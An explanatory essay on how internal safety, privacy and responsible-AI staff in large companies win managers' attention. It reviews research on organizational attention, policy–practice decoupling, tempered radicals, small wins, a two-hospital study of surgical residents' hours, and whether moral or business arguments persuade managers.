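# How internal safety advocates win attention inside large organizations

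## Why do internal safety staff have to win attention?

An internal safety advocate is an employee who tries to get their organization to prevent harm from its products, whether or not that is their formal job. Large technology companies employ many of them, with titles like privacy engineer, security analyst, AI ethicist and safety researcher. Most work outside the product team (the engineers, designers and managers who build and release a product) and can usually advise that team but not command it, so much of their job is getting busy colleagues to listen. Research on how they do this comes from management scholars, from studies of security and privacy staff and, since about 2019, from studies of responsible AI (RAI), the industry's name for work on the fairness, safety, privacy, transparency and accountability of AI systems.

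### A defect three weeks before launch

In a hypothetical case, a company plans to release a feature that summarises group chats. Three weeks before the launch, Ruth, a privacy specialist, tries it on a test account and notices that the summaries quote messages their senders have deleted. This happens because the feature reads from a stored copy of the chat, which the system refreshes only once a month. Two engineers could fix this in two weeks, but both are working on a crash that, unlike the privacy problem, would stop the launch.

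Ruth files a report about a defect. The product manager agrees that the defect is real and puts it on the list for the next release. Products must pass a launch review before release, but the reviewers only ask whether the team has filled in a privacy form, which it did months ago. Ruth can argue with the product manager, appeal to a director, ask a lawyer whether the defect breaks the law, or persuade an engineer to look at it on a Friday afternoon. Each of these options depends on someone else deciding to spend time on her problem.

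Ruth lacks formal authority, the recognised right to require or block an action, so she has to rely on influence, which works by persuasion. She wants buy-in from the product manager, meaning agreement that comes with time, money or support, but so far she has only the agreement. This seems to be common. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) describes interviews with AI ethics workers who found their colleagues mostly friendly but had little authority or money from the leadership.

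### Who decides, and what gets on the agenda

Product managers sit between senior leadership and the engineers, set a team's priorities and divide up its time. Engineers and ethics staff tend to regard them as gatekeepers who decide whether anyone acts on a concern. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 product managers in the United States about generative AI and surveyed 303 people in product management and related jobs. Google funded the work. The managers described themselves more as guardrails, who keep to standards that leadership has set and pass the hard ethical decisions upwards. Some, usually in bigger companies, assumed that another team had already dealt with the matter. A concern may therefore go undecided, because engineers expect product managers to make the decision and product managers expect their bosses to make it.

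The incentives are clearer. One interviewee, who wanted a promotion and could not get a product out, complained that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". In the survey, 37% named a lack of incentives as an obstacle to using generative AI responsibly, and 77% said it was unclear what "responsibility" looks like. (These percentages are rough, because 27% ticked "none" in the same question, so at least a few people must have ticked both "none" and an obstacle.) The actions people reported fit this picture. Nearly half had taken steps to protect data privacy, which one person can do without asking permission, while only 14% had done adversarial testing, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. Smith and colleagues include delaying a release among the actions that need backing from the organization, so Ruth's product manager may have less power to help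 her than she imagines.

Suppose, then, that the product manager takes the matter to a director. Directors have authority but very little time. The best-known theory of how limited attention shapes decisions like theirs is in *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm* (Ocasio, 1997). It builds on Herbert Simon's observation, made half a century earlier, that people can consider only a few of their alternatives and a few of the consequences. Ocasio defined attention as the noticing, interpreting and focusing of time and effort on both issues (problems, opportunities, threats) and answers (proposals, projects, routines). In this theory, decision-makers act on the few issues and answers they have in focus, and their focus depends less on their character than on the situation they are in at that moment. The firm's rules, resources and relationships, in turn, determine which situations they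 get into and which issues come up there.

Ocasio gives the example of a committee meeting, where the agenda, the length and even the location affect what members think about. If they meet in a factory, manufacturing problems come to mind more easily. Ruth's company might have a half-hour launch meeting every week whose agenda covers only the open crashes and the release date. A director who cares a lot about privacy could sit through every meeting without thinking of it. On this view, Ruth might gain more by getting privacy onto the agenda than by making the director care more about it.

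The theory is plausible, and *Research Frontiers on the Attention-Based View of the Firm* (Joseph and colleagues, 2024) still describes it as influential in strategy research. But Ocasio offered it as a set of concepts and mechanisms, drawn mostly from earlier work, and not as a finished theory. It gives an advocate a reason to care about agendas, deadlines and reports, though it doesn't estimate how much they matter compared with other factors, such as who the director is.

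### When the company already has a rule

Suppose Ruth's company has also published a policy promising users that deleted messages disappear. Such a promise often does not settle the matter because of what sociologists call decoupling, a gap between an organization's stated policy and its practice, or between its practice and the intended result.

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) distinguished an organization's formal structure, meaning its offices, programs and policies, from its day-to-day work. Organizations adopt much of that structure, they argued, because the outside world expects it. A firm without a safety program looks negligent, so it sets one up and gains legitimacy whether or not the program makes anything safer. But general rules fit particular jobs badly, and close inspection would make the mismatch public. Organizations therefore inspect little, leave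 staff to work out the details among themselves, and keep their goals vague. For example, Meyer and Rowan wrote that "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients" and that schools produce students rather than learning.

*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) argued that this familiar gap between policy and practice had drawn attention away from a more common one, between means and ends. Ruth's company has both. Nobody on the chat team checked the stored copies against the published promise, so practice departs from policy. The team also filled in the privacy form exactly as the rules require, but the form has no question about stored copies, so following the rules doesn't protect deleted messages. An advocate who mistakes one problem for the other will ask for the wrong fix, such as stricter enforcement of the form, which would not have caught this defect.

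Meyer and Rowan thought that people in decoupled organizations often sincerely believe in the official structure and work hard behind the scenes to keep things running. For this reason, they thought, such organizations value the ability to get along with others. This fits Ruth's situation, since she can cite the policy but still needs a colleague willing to act on it.

### How common the problem is

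For AI the broadest evidence is a literature review from August 2026. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, collected 161 peer-reviewed studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, in which researchers had interviewed, surveyed, observed or otherwise worked with practitioners in industry. More than 120 of the 161 report that companies often do not prioritise RAI work compared with other AI development. Practitioners describe teams with too few people, deadlines that model developers have set without them, and resistance from leaders when RAI work would cost money or delay a launch. (The review also lists the arguments that they use to win support, from reputation to regulation.)

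This figure counts papers, not companies, so it does not mean that three in four companies neglect the work. People who volunteer for an interview about RAI are also probably more frustrated than average. The reviewers belong to the field they reviewed. All of them have written studies that met the review's criteria, and five of the nine work at Microsoft Research. Still, studies by many different teams report the complaint, from the first papers to the last, so it probably has some basis.

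Deng and colleagues also found that RAI work changed over the period. In the earlier studies it was mostly improvised, and individual advocates started it. Developers came across biases by accident, or began a fairness check after a chat at the water cooler. From 2023 on, the studies describe dedicated jobs, established procedures for fairness testing and standard documentation, which counts towards some employees' performance targets. The evidence for this trend is a little indirect, since it mostly compares different people at different companies in different years. However, one researcher interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and went back to them in 2023, and they too perceived that AI ethics had become a more important issue. Ruth's counterpart in AI ethics is therefore now more likely to have a job title and a procedure to follow. Neither gives them formal authority, and the recent studies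 still report large differences in staffing between RAI and core AI development.

### Four kinds of safety staff

The review's scope limits what one can conclude about advocates. Deng and colleagues left out studies of ordinary software security and privacy, and most of the studies they included concern older, predictive machine learning rather than generative AI. Deng and colleagues name OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as organizations that researchers still need to study. Lessons from one of these settings do not transfer easily to another, because safety staff differ in their legal backing and in what they can measure.

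Security staff have the easiest time proving a point. They can often break into the product in front of the people who built it, and they can count how many vulnerabilities a team has open and how many it has closed. Their legal position is more mixed. For instance, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, requires companies to secure personal data but creates no protected post for the staff who secure it.

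For privacy, the law does create such a post, the data protection officer, though only some organizations have to appoint one. *Article 38* of the GDPR forbids the company to tell the officer how to do the job, or to dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it, and the officer reports directly to the highest level of management. Under guidelines from the Article 29 Working Party, a body of European privacy regulators, the company should consult the officer from the earliest possible stage and write down its reasons when it rejects the officer's advice. A delayed promotion can count as a penalty, and so can the mere threat of a penalty. But the officer has no decision-making power beyond the tasks that the law lists, and the company remains responsible for the decision. If Ruth held this post, she should have heard about the chat feature long before the last three weeks, and she could put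 her objection to the board, but she could not stop the launch.

Legal backing of this kind seems to draw attention. Deng and colleagues found four surveys that asked practitioners to rank responsible AI concerns. Privacy ranked first in all four, which the reviewers attributed to regulation.

AI ethics staff have no comparable post, and they also have trouble showing results. Ali and colleagues reported that ethics is hard to quantify in companies that reward what they can measure. Some staff can appeal to laws on discrimination or privacy, mainly in fields like finance, hiring and healthcare. Even there, according to the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, companies often require fairness testing but rarely assign anyone with the expertise to do it. This fits the gap between formal rules and practice that Meyer and Rowan described.

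Staff who work on catastrophic risk, such as the danger that an advanced AI system contributes to mass casualties, have the hardest results to measure. The events they want to prevent have mostly never happened, so they argue from tests and forecasts. The California Legislature's *SB 53* has given them some legal support since January 2026. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) summarizes the act, which requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and share their assessments of catastrophic risk. The act also protects covered employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety to the authorities or a superior. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that large developers must run an anonymous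 internal channel for such reports, update the reporting employee every month, and give officers and directors a summary every quarter. In Ocasio's terms, legislators have put an item on the board's agenda. These protections do not include a right to block a release.

A tactic that works for a security engineer who can demonstrate a break-in may therefore do little for an ethicist who has found a statistical disparity, or for a safety researcher who has only a forecast.

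### What each kind of study can show

The 161 studies in the review used methods suited to different questions. Of these studies, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops. Three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch people work and ask them about it. Two ran controlled experiments.

Interviews are the best way to find out which tactics advocates try and why they expect them to succeed, but they are less reliable for showing whether a tactic worked. Suppose Ruth gives up on written reports and shows the product manager a summary that quotes one of the manager's own deleted messages, and the fix goes in before launch. A year later, she will tell a researcher that the demonstration worked. But she may not know that the engineers had solved their crash early and had a week to spare. Interviewers also hear little from people who gave up or whose employers forbid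 them to talk. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 professionals and got 25 interviews, and many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements.

A survey can show how common a tactic or condition is and what goes along with it, but it is much weaker evidence about causes. Smith and colleagues report that a company policy on generative AI makes adversarial testing about 14 times more likely. That figure is an odds ratio, which overstates the difference when read as a ratio of probabilities. If 5 in 100 people did such testing without a policy, an odds ratio of 14.4 would mean that about 43 in 100 did it with one, or roughly nine times as many. The bigger problem is that the same respondents reported both the policy and the testing. The policy may have led to the testing, or, as Smith and colleagues suggest, companies that take the risk seriously may do both.

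A field study observes work on the product more directly. A researcher who spent half a year inside Ruth's company would see the report fail, the crash go away and the fix go in, as well as the failed attempts that nobody remembers to mention in an interview. But the researcher would learn about only one company, which had to agree to the visit, and still could not say what would have happened without the demonstration.

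Ocasio's main evidence that situations steer attention comes from field experiments on littering in parks and parking garages, by the psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues. They varied the amount of litter on the ground, the signs on display, and whether an accomplice dropped something. People littered less in clean places than in dirty ones, and less still when a single piece of rubbish lay on the ground. Seeing the accomplice litter in a clean place also reduced littering. Imitation cannot explain these last two results. More likely, the lone piece of litter reminded people of the rule against littering. Because the experimenters controlled what people saw, they could attribute the difference in behaviour to it. However, they studied strangers in public places, and their findings may not hold for directors in a launch meeting.

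In a similar test at a software company, researchers would give demonstrations to a randomly chosen half of the product teams and written reports to the rest. To learn whether demonstrations change products, they would have to count the defects that teams fixed before launch. Asking managers whether they were persuaded, or counting how many came to a follow-up meeting, would not be enough, because a manager can say yes, attend the meeting and still ship on the planned date.

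## How do tempered radicals change an organization from inside?

Since the late 1980s, management scholars have studied people who want to change what their company does and also keep working there. In *Tempered Radicalism and the Politics of Ambivalence and Change*, Meyerson and Scully (1995) called them tempered radicals, people committed both to their organization and to a cause, community or ideology at odds with the organization's dominant culture. A feminist who is also a loyal executive at a mostly male company is a typical case.

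The paper draws on interviews, conversations, archival reports and Meyerson and Scully's personal reflections. The research began with 30 interviews, with people as different as neurosurgeons and secretaries. Meyerson and Scully considered themselves tempered radicals and wrote for others like them as well as about them. The paper is therefore a good guide to what the position feels like, but it is weak evidence of how often tempered radicals succeed.

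### Belonging and not belonging

"Tempered" has several meanings, as Mirjam Glessmer explains in *Currently reading Meyerson & Scully (1995)*. Tempered radicals are moderate, have toughened like steel, and have a temper. They are also ambivalent, which in this literature means that they feel two commitments at once, not that they are indecisive. Meyerson and Scully treated this ambivalence as lasting.

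CGO Insights' *Tempered Radicalism*, a briefing from Simmons University, describes a woman who wanted her employer to provide on-site child care. If she lobbied for it right away, she might be seen as a strident campaigner and miss a promotion, but if she waited until she was senior, she might wait too long. People in her situation often want to end the tension, and they can do so by leaving or by assimilating, but the organization loses its critic either way.

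According to the briefing, people who put up with the tension can make use of it. They fit in well enough for colleagues to take them seriously, and they know how the organization works. They also remember what they object to, so they can choose when to act, find others who hide similar views, and make quiet changes.

Tempered radicals are accused of hypocrisy by colleagues, who find them too radical, and by friends in the movement, who find them too conservative. Both may suspect them of putting on an act. Meyerson and Scully replied that a tempered radical has two identities and that both are real. In *The Tempered Radicals* (2004), however, Meyerson recommended separating "front stage" performances, which create an appearance of conformity, from "backstage" acts that keep one's sense of self alive. This advice fits the earlier reply badly, because a person who follows it is staging something,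 even if she has good reasons.

Isolation is another strain. A tempered radical may keep her distance from one group so that the other will trust her, and end up close to neither. Meyerson and Scully thought this got worse as people rose in the hierarchy. They recommended keeping strong ties with people on both sides, for support and to stay fluent in both ways of talking. Occasionally using an outsider's language at work can also prompt hidden allies to reveal themselves.

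The most serious danger is co-optation, the gradual absorption of critics into the system they set out to change. It can happen without anyone deliberately abandoning their principles. A woman who wants child care, for example, might decide to keep quiet until her promotion. Each time she conforms, such as by laughing at a sexist joke, she strengthens the norm she dislikes. By the time she has some power, she also has more to lose. Le Vaul-Grimwood, Naik and colleagues (2023) add in *Tempered radicalism* that she may have stopped seeing the problem. Meyerson proposed small acts along the way as the main defence, because they remind people what they care about.

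### Quiet tactics

Meyerson later interviewed 182 people in three companies, plus 56 other professionals who described themselves as change agents. She used these interviews to write a book, *Tempered Radicals*, and an article, *Radical Change, the Quiet Way* (2001), which set out four tactics.

The quietest method is disruptive self-expression, which means acting in a way that feels right to you and that others notice. One department manager took the Jewish holidays off, although this was not the norm in his office. His staff saw that they could observe their own holidays. Colleagues who had watched him did the same after they were promoted. The company eventually adopted a policy that made such absences easier, although the manager had not asked anyone to change a rule.

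Verbal jujitsu turns an insensitive remark or action back on itself. The CGO Insights briefing describes a similar incident, though it does not use the term. When Jennifer Donaldson, the only woman at her level in a medical equipment company, began to answer an executive's question, the men around the table interrupted her and argued among themselves. She told them that if they wanted to get work done they could start listening to each other, and that otherwise she wouldn't waste her time there. They could hardly object to her appeal to efficiency, which they all claimed to value. The president thanked her and promised to run better meetings, and several of the men admitted that they hated the shouting too.

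Variable-term opportunism means being ready to use both short and long opportunities, from a remark in a meeting to a project that takes years. Barbara Waugh, a manager at Hewlett-Packard, spent eight months in the late 1990s planning a conference on environmental sustainability. Then the company cancelled all conferences to save money. Some of her speakers worked for important customers, so Waugh renamed the event a "customer visit", removed every poster that called it a conference, and let employees know that anyone could come. The event took place in September 1998, and 150 people attended. Renaming it was also a form of issue selling, the effort to get senior managers to notice and act on an issue.

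Strategic alliance building means finding people whose support makes a proposal harder to dismiss. Elsa Jackson, a Jamaican marketing executive at a cosmetics company, disliked advertisements that showed Caribbean women as housekeepers and nannies, but she didn't want to seem over-sensitive. She rehearsed her complaint with trusted colleagues in another department, who welcomed it more than she had expected. When she took it to the advertising group, the company quickly withdrew several campaigns, and the group recruited a woman of colour. Waugh's event had a similar purpose on a larger scale, bringing together employees who had each thought they were alone. By 2004, about 500 of them belonged to a sustainability network.

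These stories show that the tactics are possible, and a few end in a change that one could check, like the holiday policy or the withdrawn advertisements. They are much weaker evidence that the tactics caused those changes. By 2004 Hewlett-Packard gave preference to suppliers with sound environmental practices, and Meyerson traced this to the customer visit. But many large companies adopted environmental goals in those years, and Hewlett-Packard might have done so without Waugh. Some of the people in Meyerson's examples also had formal authority. Rick Fox, who persuaded the staff of a Shell oil platform to adopt safety and environmental goals, was its operations manager. His persuasion may have mattered a great deal, but his authority over the staff may have helped too.

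### How small wins might add up

Meyerson's tactics mostly produce modest results. She expects these to lead to larger ones, based on an argument by the psychologist Karl Weick. Writing about social problems like hunger and crime in *Small Wins*, Weick (1984) argued that calling a problem enormous can spur people to act but also agitates them. Agitated people, in his account, fall back on old habits and miss details, while people who see a problem as manageable stay calm enough to think.

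Weick defined a small win as "a concrete, complete, implemented outcome of moderate importance", so a manager's promise to look into something would not count. In one of his examples, the Task Force on Gay Liberation campaigned against the Library of Congress's practice of filing books on gay liberation under abnormal sexual relations, and in 1972 the library reclassified them as books on varieties of sexual life. In another, William Ruckelshaus, head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, had a mandate to clean up everything, but on the agency's first day he began with an obscure 80-year-old law that let him sue five large cities over water pollution.

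Weick argues that one win makes another more likely because it changes the people involved. New allies bring their own ideas, opponents adjust their habits, and resources flow towards whoever seems to be winning. Opponents lose little, so they have less reason to fight back, and they can accept a specific result while disagreeing with the values behind it. People also learn from each attempt where the resistance is.

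Small wins also survive interruptions, such as the arrival of a new boss. Weick borrowed a fable about someone who has to count a thousand sheets of paper and loses track whenever somebody interrupts. A person who counts straight through may have to recount as many as 999 sheets. Putting the sheets into stacks of a hundred as they are counted reduces the worst case to recounting nine stacks and 99 loose sheets.

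Weick thought it impossible to plan a series of wins in advance, because the next problem someone can solve is seldom the next logical step towards a goal, and each win changes the conditions for the one after it. He did not claim that the wins would lead to any particular place. People can later arrange their wins into a story of steady progress, but he warned against mistaking that story for a plan. This makes the idea hard to test with interviews, because a person looking back at the end of a career will make ten unrelated improvements sound like a campaign.

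Some of Weick's evidence also suggests a limit to small wins. At five DuPont rayon plants between 1929 and 1960, minor technical changes, such as introducing forklift trucks, produced more than two thirds of the fall in production costs. But ten to fifteen years after a major change, the minor improvements had almost stopped. Weick left open whether minor changes depend on earlier major ones. If they do, people who pursue only small wins will eventually run out of them.

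He expected critics to call the strategy naive. He answered that optimistic people act more firmly, that firm action can bring order to a loosely organized situation, and that a small failure does limited damage. These are decent reasons to try the strategy, but they are not evidence that it usually works.

### Two hospitals, one rule

Katherine Kellogg's study of surgeons gives better evidence, because she observed a failure as well as a success. Kellogg, an organizational researcher at MIT, spent 15 months in two American teaching hospitals that she called Advent and Bayshore. In *Operating Room* (2009), she asked why the same reform took hold in only one of them. Surgical residents, doctors in hands-on training after medical school, had traditionally worked 100 to 120 hours a week. From July 2003 a new regulation limited them to 80, to protect patients and improve the residents' lives.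 In its first year, interns (first-year residents) kept to the limit in only a third of general surgery programs.

Both hospitals prepared a year early by creating a night team of residents. Interns, who had been arriving at 4 a.m. and leaving at 9 p.m., could now hand over their unfinished routine work at 6 p.m. But most of the night staff were more senior than the interns, and in surgery a junior did not ask a senior to do paperwork. Handing over work also conflicted with the ideal of the "iron man", who can endure anything and never leaves a patient to someone else.

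Kellogg called the people who resisted the change "defenders." They included the staff surgeons and many senior residents, even though the new system shortened the senior residents' own hours. She told MIT News that many trainees did not want shorter hours, although they often fell asleep while she was observing them. Defenders rewarded interns who stayed late by giving them interesting cases. They gossiped about interns who tried to hand work over, and some surgeons then spent less time teaching those interns. Interns at both hospitals soon gave up trying to hand work over.

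Each hospital also had reformers, and they were no more common where the reform succeeded. In Kellogg's early interviews, 12 of 28 senior and chief residents at Advent privately supported the change, against 11 of 17 at Bayshore. At both hospitals, the reformers met at lunch tables and in on-call rooms, told each other stories of defiance, and complained about the "old school". In time they persuaded the directors to restate the rule, and the interns began handing over work again. Defenders on the night team then "forgot" to do the work. When this disrupted operations the next morning, defenders blamed the interns.

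The hospitals diverged from this point, which Kellogg attributes to the afternoon meeting. At Advent, the chief, the senior resident, the intern and usually the night resident on each service met in a private room to go over their patients. The hospital assigned residents to services at random, so in some months a service happened to have only reformers. Its meeting then became what Kellogg called a relational space, a setting away from defenders, with time to talk about more than the work itself and someone present from every job the change affects. At Bayshore, the same meeting took place in a lounge where other residents were using the computers, and usually only the intern and a more senior resident attended.

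In these rooms Advent's reformers worked out how to do the job differently. One intern no longer came in early enough to write notes on his patients before surgery. The night resident offered to write them, and the chief agreed that on busy nights the notes could wait until later in the day. They practised new roles, with the chief as a "coach" instead of a "commander". They also justified the change to each other with everyone present, so an intern who handed over work knew that the night resident and the chief both approved. One intern said, "I'm not asking for a favor. I'm just sticking by the rules." Bayshore's reformers had some of the same ideas but seldom had the right people together, and when something went wrong there, the intern blamed himself.

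Advent's interns therefore kept handing over work, defenders on the night team kept leaving it undone, and the staff surgeons grew angrier. Reformers could now point out that handovers went smoothly on the services where everyone cooperated. They proposed replacing the least cooperative night staff, senior residents who each worked only a night or two a week, with one intern. Ten and a half months after the reform began, the surgeons agreed. Bayshore's reformers had made the same proposal, but its surgeons refused and the reformers stopped trying.

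Kellogg tracked 101 handover meetings, 56 in person and the rest through detailed reports. Before the reform, interns didn't pass on routine work in any of the meetings at either hospital. After the changes had settled, they did so in 91% of 35 meetings at Advent and in none of 30 at Bayshore. According to interviews, the interns' week fell from about 120 hours to 80 at Advent. At Bayshore it fell to about 100, because the night team had relieved them of most nights on call.

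This is a change in what people did, which most studies of advocacy do not measure. But the study compared two hospitals that differed in more than their meeting rooms. For example, Advent had a more prestigious program. Kellogg replied that prestige would have produced attempts at change all over Advent, whereas in the afternoon meetings she saw them only on services without defenders. She conceded that the reformers at Advent may have had better social skills or useful connections that she could not observe. Both hospitals had supportive directors and committed reformers, so she could not tell how much the directors or the reformers contributed. She also did not measure whether patients were safer, so her study does not address the gap between means and ends that Bromley and Powell described.

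Her study supports only part of the theory of tempered radicals. It suggests that both having allies and which allies are in the room matter. It offers less support for working quietly. Advent's reformers had a regulation behind them, and they won by persisting in an open conflict that disrupted surgery until the surgeons gave way.

### Objections to the theory

Successful insiders are easier to find than failed ones, as in most interview research. Most of the cases in Meyerson's book come from unnamed companies, according to Publishers Weekly's review of *Tempered Radicals* (2001), so readers cannot check them. Interviews probably miss some successes too. Meyerson thought that tempered radicals may be invisible even to the people they help, and the CGO Insights briefing mentions women who bring about change but deny that they are change agents. However, unseen successes cannot help us estimate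 how often the tactics work.

Kellogg's study shows how misleading success stories can be. At Advent, where reform succeeded, reformers bonded over lunch against the old school and talked in terms of "us" and "them" in 77% of the lunch-table and call-room meetings that Kellogg recorded. At Bayshore, where reform failed, the figure was 83%. A researcher who had visited only Advent might well have concluded that solidarity explained the reformers' success. Kellogg pointed out that earlier research on such gatherings had looked only at movements that succeeded.

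Another objection is that small wins may not change an organization's main decisions. One of Meyerson's activists got her company to introduce recycling bins, computers that switched themselves off, a bottle bank and fair-trade coffee. Employees began to talk about conservation, and more small wins followed. But none of those four changes affects what the company makes or how it makes it. Meyerson and Scully themselves acknowledged that people who take whatever opportunity comes up may lose sight of the larger problem.

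Meyerson argued in part that small wins show that things can be different, even when the wins stay small. But she thought that people with a large and specific target, such as a major shift in policy or in how a company distributes its resources, do better to act together, especially when they lack formal authority. This concession is reasonable and fits what happened at Advent, but it means that individual quiet tactics are weakest for the decisions that matter most to many advocates.

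The last objection is that tempered radicals have to moderate their approach to stay in the organization, and that this gives up too much. Le Vaul-Grimwood and colleagues, five academics at a Scottish university, used the theory to examine their own careers and disagreed on this point. Two worried that "tempered" weakens "radical" and helps to preserve the status quo. Two others thought that open radicals achieve less, because attention shifts from the problem to the person who raised it, and colleagues can then dismiss her. The study draws only on the five academics' own writing and one long conversation, so it illustrates the disagreement but does not settle it.

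Activists in social movements face the same choice. Those who settle for minor reforms may never challenge the status quo, while those who refuse every reform end up isolated, according to Waging Nonviolence (2021), a publication on activism. *Two routes to degeneration, two routes to utopia* (Shanahan, 2024) describes a trap in which organizations that want to change the economic system avoid co-optation by withdrawing from the engagement that change requires.

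A more hopeful reply is that moderates don't have to do everything. Conner and Epstein (2007), writing about nonprofits, quote the Stanford sociologist William Barnett, who considers it a mistake to ask whether purists or pragmatists do more for a cause. Purists alarm the public and push for laws, and pragmatists negotiate the compromises that this pressure makes possible. The hospitals partly fit this pattern. Their directors set up the night teams because they feared losing accreditation, and staff surgeons went along at first because Congress was considering a bill on residents' hours. Advent probably needed that outside pressure to change, but Bayshore was under the same pressure.

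## Which arguments move managers: profit, law or morality?

Barbara Waugh saved her conference at Hewlett-Packard by changing the stated reason for holding it. An internal safety advocate also has to choose which reason to give in almost every message. Ruth, the privacy specialist in the hypothetical case, could tell her product manager that quoting deleted messages will drive customers away, that it may break the law, or that it wrongs the people who deleted them. All three points may be true, but the manager will probably remember only one. Researchers call this choice of which aspect of an issue to stress "framing".

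### How employees sell an issue

The management scholars Jane Dutton and Susan Ashford proposed a theory of issue selling in 1993. They argued that no issue is important in itself, and that a new competitor or a rise in complaints becomes a priority partly because somebody persuades senior managers that it matters to the organization's performance. Ocasio's theory explains why senior managers can attend to so few issues, and Dutton and Ashford looked at the people who compete for the managers' attention.

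In 2001, with Regina O'Neill and Katherine Lawrence, they published a study of how this works in practice. They asked 42 middle managers at a nonprofit hospital to describe successful and failed attempts to interest top managers in an issue, and collected 82 accounts. An issue could be anything that might affect the hospital's performance, from a budget increase to patient safety.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *Issue Selling in the Organization* describes how the managers packaged issues, for example by presenting them like a business plan or tying them to a goal that top managers already had. The managers also drew in peers and superiors through formal or informal routes. They managed the process by using official channels, studying the issue before raising it, and judging when to press on and when to bring others in.

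Ruth could present her defect as a threat to the launch, which is how the product manager already sees the crash. She could also involve the company's lawyer, so that the product manager hears about the problem from two people. Timing is harder because she has only a week to spare before the launch, though it would be natural to wait until the engineers have dealt with the crash.

To make these moves well, the hospital managers relied on their knowledge of the organization. They knew who an issue would affect, who might object, and which strategic problems top managers were struggling with. They also knew which kinds of data important people used and how those people liked to see it presented. Sellers needed this knowledge as well as good evidence, because they had to decide in what order and form to present the evidence. An outside expert with a better report might therefore do worse than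 an average insider.

The successful sellers also toned down radical ideas, broke complicated issues into pieces and introduced them slowly. This resembles Weick's small wins and has a similar weakness. If Ruth tones down her request until the product manager accepts it, she may end up with only a line in the help pages saying that summaries can include older messages, with the defect still not fixed.

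The study covers one hospital and depends on the sellers' memories, so it is best read as a record of what experienced managers believe. A longer study, *Developing Issue-Selling Effectiveness over Time*, supports part of it. It draws on six years of observation, documents and interviews at a high-tech manufacturer, where a group of employees tried to get environmental considerations into the design of new manufacturing processes. The group's moves changed a great deal as it gradually built up assets and learned from earlier attempts. Its moves got attention and action when they matched how the people it was trying to persuade already thought about their work. An advocate whose first pitch fails may therefore have learned something she can use on the same colleagues later.

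### Why employees talk about money

Most employees who raise social issues seem to assume managers think in terms of money. Scott Sonenshein, a management professor, reported in 2006 that employees emphasize the economic side of such issues and downplay the moral side. They do this most when the listener has higher status or little interest in social responsibility, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review (2007). Sonenshein demonstrated the effect with MBA students, who picked a social issue that mattered to them and first gave their private reasons for caring about it. The gap between private reasons and public arguments shrinks as people gain power in the organization, according to Rice Business, the business school where Sonenshein teaches.

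Power does not always have this effect. Mayer (2016), in *Does the Moral Case Work at Work?*, quotes Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, who cancelled all the company's events in Indiana in 2015 in protest at a state law on religious freedom. Benioff had little need to please a boss, yet he said afterwards, "I deliberately sought to make a business case -- not a moral case." Howard Schultz of Starbucks took the opposite approach in 2013. When religious groups boycotted the company over its support for gay marriage, he said that the decision to support it was not an economic one.

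Sonenshein concluded that people who speak to their audience's concerns can bring about change even in unwelcoming places. That may be right, but the experiment studied how students word their arguments, and researchers have to ask the audience to find out whether those arguments work.

### Testing moral language

Sonenshein and Ashford later did this with two other management scholars, David Mayer and Madeline Ong, in *The money or the morals?* (Mayer et al., 2019). The paper reports three field surveys and one vignette experiment, in which participants respond to an invented situation. It concludes that moral language influences managers most, especially when the employee connects it to the organization's values or mission, a connection the researchers call "fit".

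Rice Business' *How To Get Company Buy In For Your Cause* describes a survey in which 141 working adults recalled raising a social issue with a superior, such as local charities, disaster relief, or gender and race at work. Moral language was much more strongly associated with success when the argument fitted the organization's values. The employees judged their own success, which weakens this evidence.

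Another survey avoided this problem by recruiting 88 pairs, each an employee and a manager the employee had tried to persuade. The employees reported whether they had appealed to values, made a business case, or linked their argument to the company's mission. The managers rated how persuasive the employee had been and reported whether the organization had gone on to support the cause. Michigan Ross' *Fostering Social Change at Work Takes More Than Money* reports the same pattern. Moral language linked to the company's mission went with more attention, time and money for the issue than economic language or moral language alone.

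Mayer and colleagues also found that managers who responded to a fitting moral argument expected to feel guilty if they did nothing. The argument probably worked through this guilt rather than by inspiring them to do good. Ruth might therefore talk about what the company owes its users, since it has already promised them that deleted messages disappear.

These surveys can't easily separate the effect of an employee's words from the effect of working in a sympathetic company. Rice Business uses a water utility to illustrate fit, since its managers are easier to recruit for a clean-water campaign than a paper mill's. The utility's managers probably cared about clean water before any employee spoke to them, so an employee there will find it easy both to mention the company's mission and to get a yes, even if the wording makes no difference.

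An experiment gave the theory less support. Mayer and colleagues asked 170 adults to imagine that they supervised an employee at a manufacturing company who proposed a green technology. The participants read business and moral arguments for it and rated how persuasive the employee was. Michigan Ross reports that the economic framing did better than the moral one. Mayer suggested that participants may have answered as they thought a manager should, with profit in mind. This explanation is reasonable, since most people asked to play a manager will play a hard-headed one, but real managers may also believe that their job is to put profit first.

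The advantage also looks modest. Mayer's 2016 slides describe an earlier, five-study version of the research, in which the business case had no effect, moral arguments sometimes helped, and moral arguments with fit persuaded best. The axis of the chart comparing them runs only from 5 to 6, so the most and least effective arguments differed by at most one point on what was probably a seven-point scale.

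The best argument may also depend on who is listening. The same slides summarize three studies of how a company's stated reasons for valuing diversity affect how managers hire. The business case had no direct effect overall, but it worked better with white men, while the moral case worked better with women and members of racial minorities. An average across all managers would hide this difference, which matters to Ruth because she only has to persuade one or two of them.

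Together, these studies give fairly good reason to doubt that a financial argument is always the safest, but weaker reason to believe that a moral one works better. They also concern causes such as charity and conservation, where a manager who agrees has to find some money or time. A manager who agrees with Ruth may have to miss a launch date, and none of the issues in these studies required that kind of sacrifice.

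### What responsible AI staff say works

People who work on responsible AI use a wider range of arguments. In their review, Deng and colleagues found four main things practitioners thought could persuade their teams or leaders to support the work: reducing the effort it takes, long-term profit and reputation, customer demand, and regulation.

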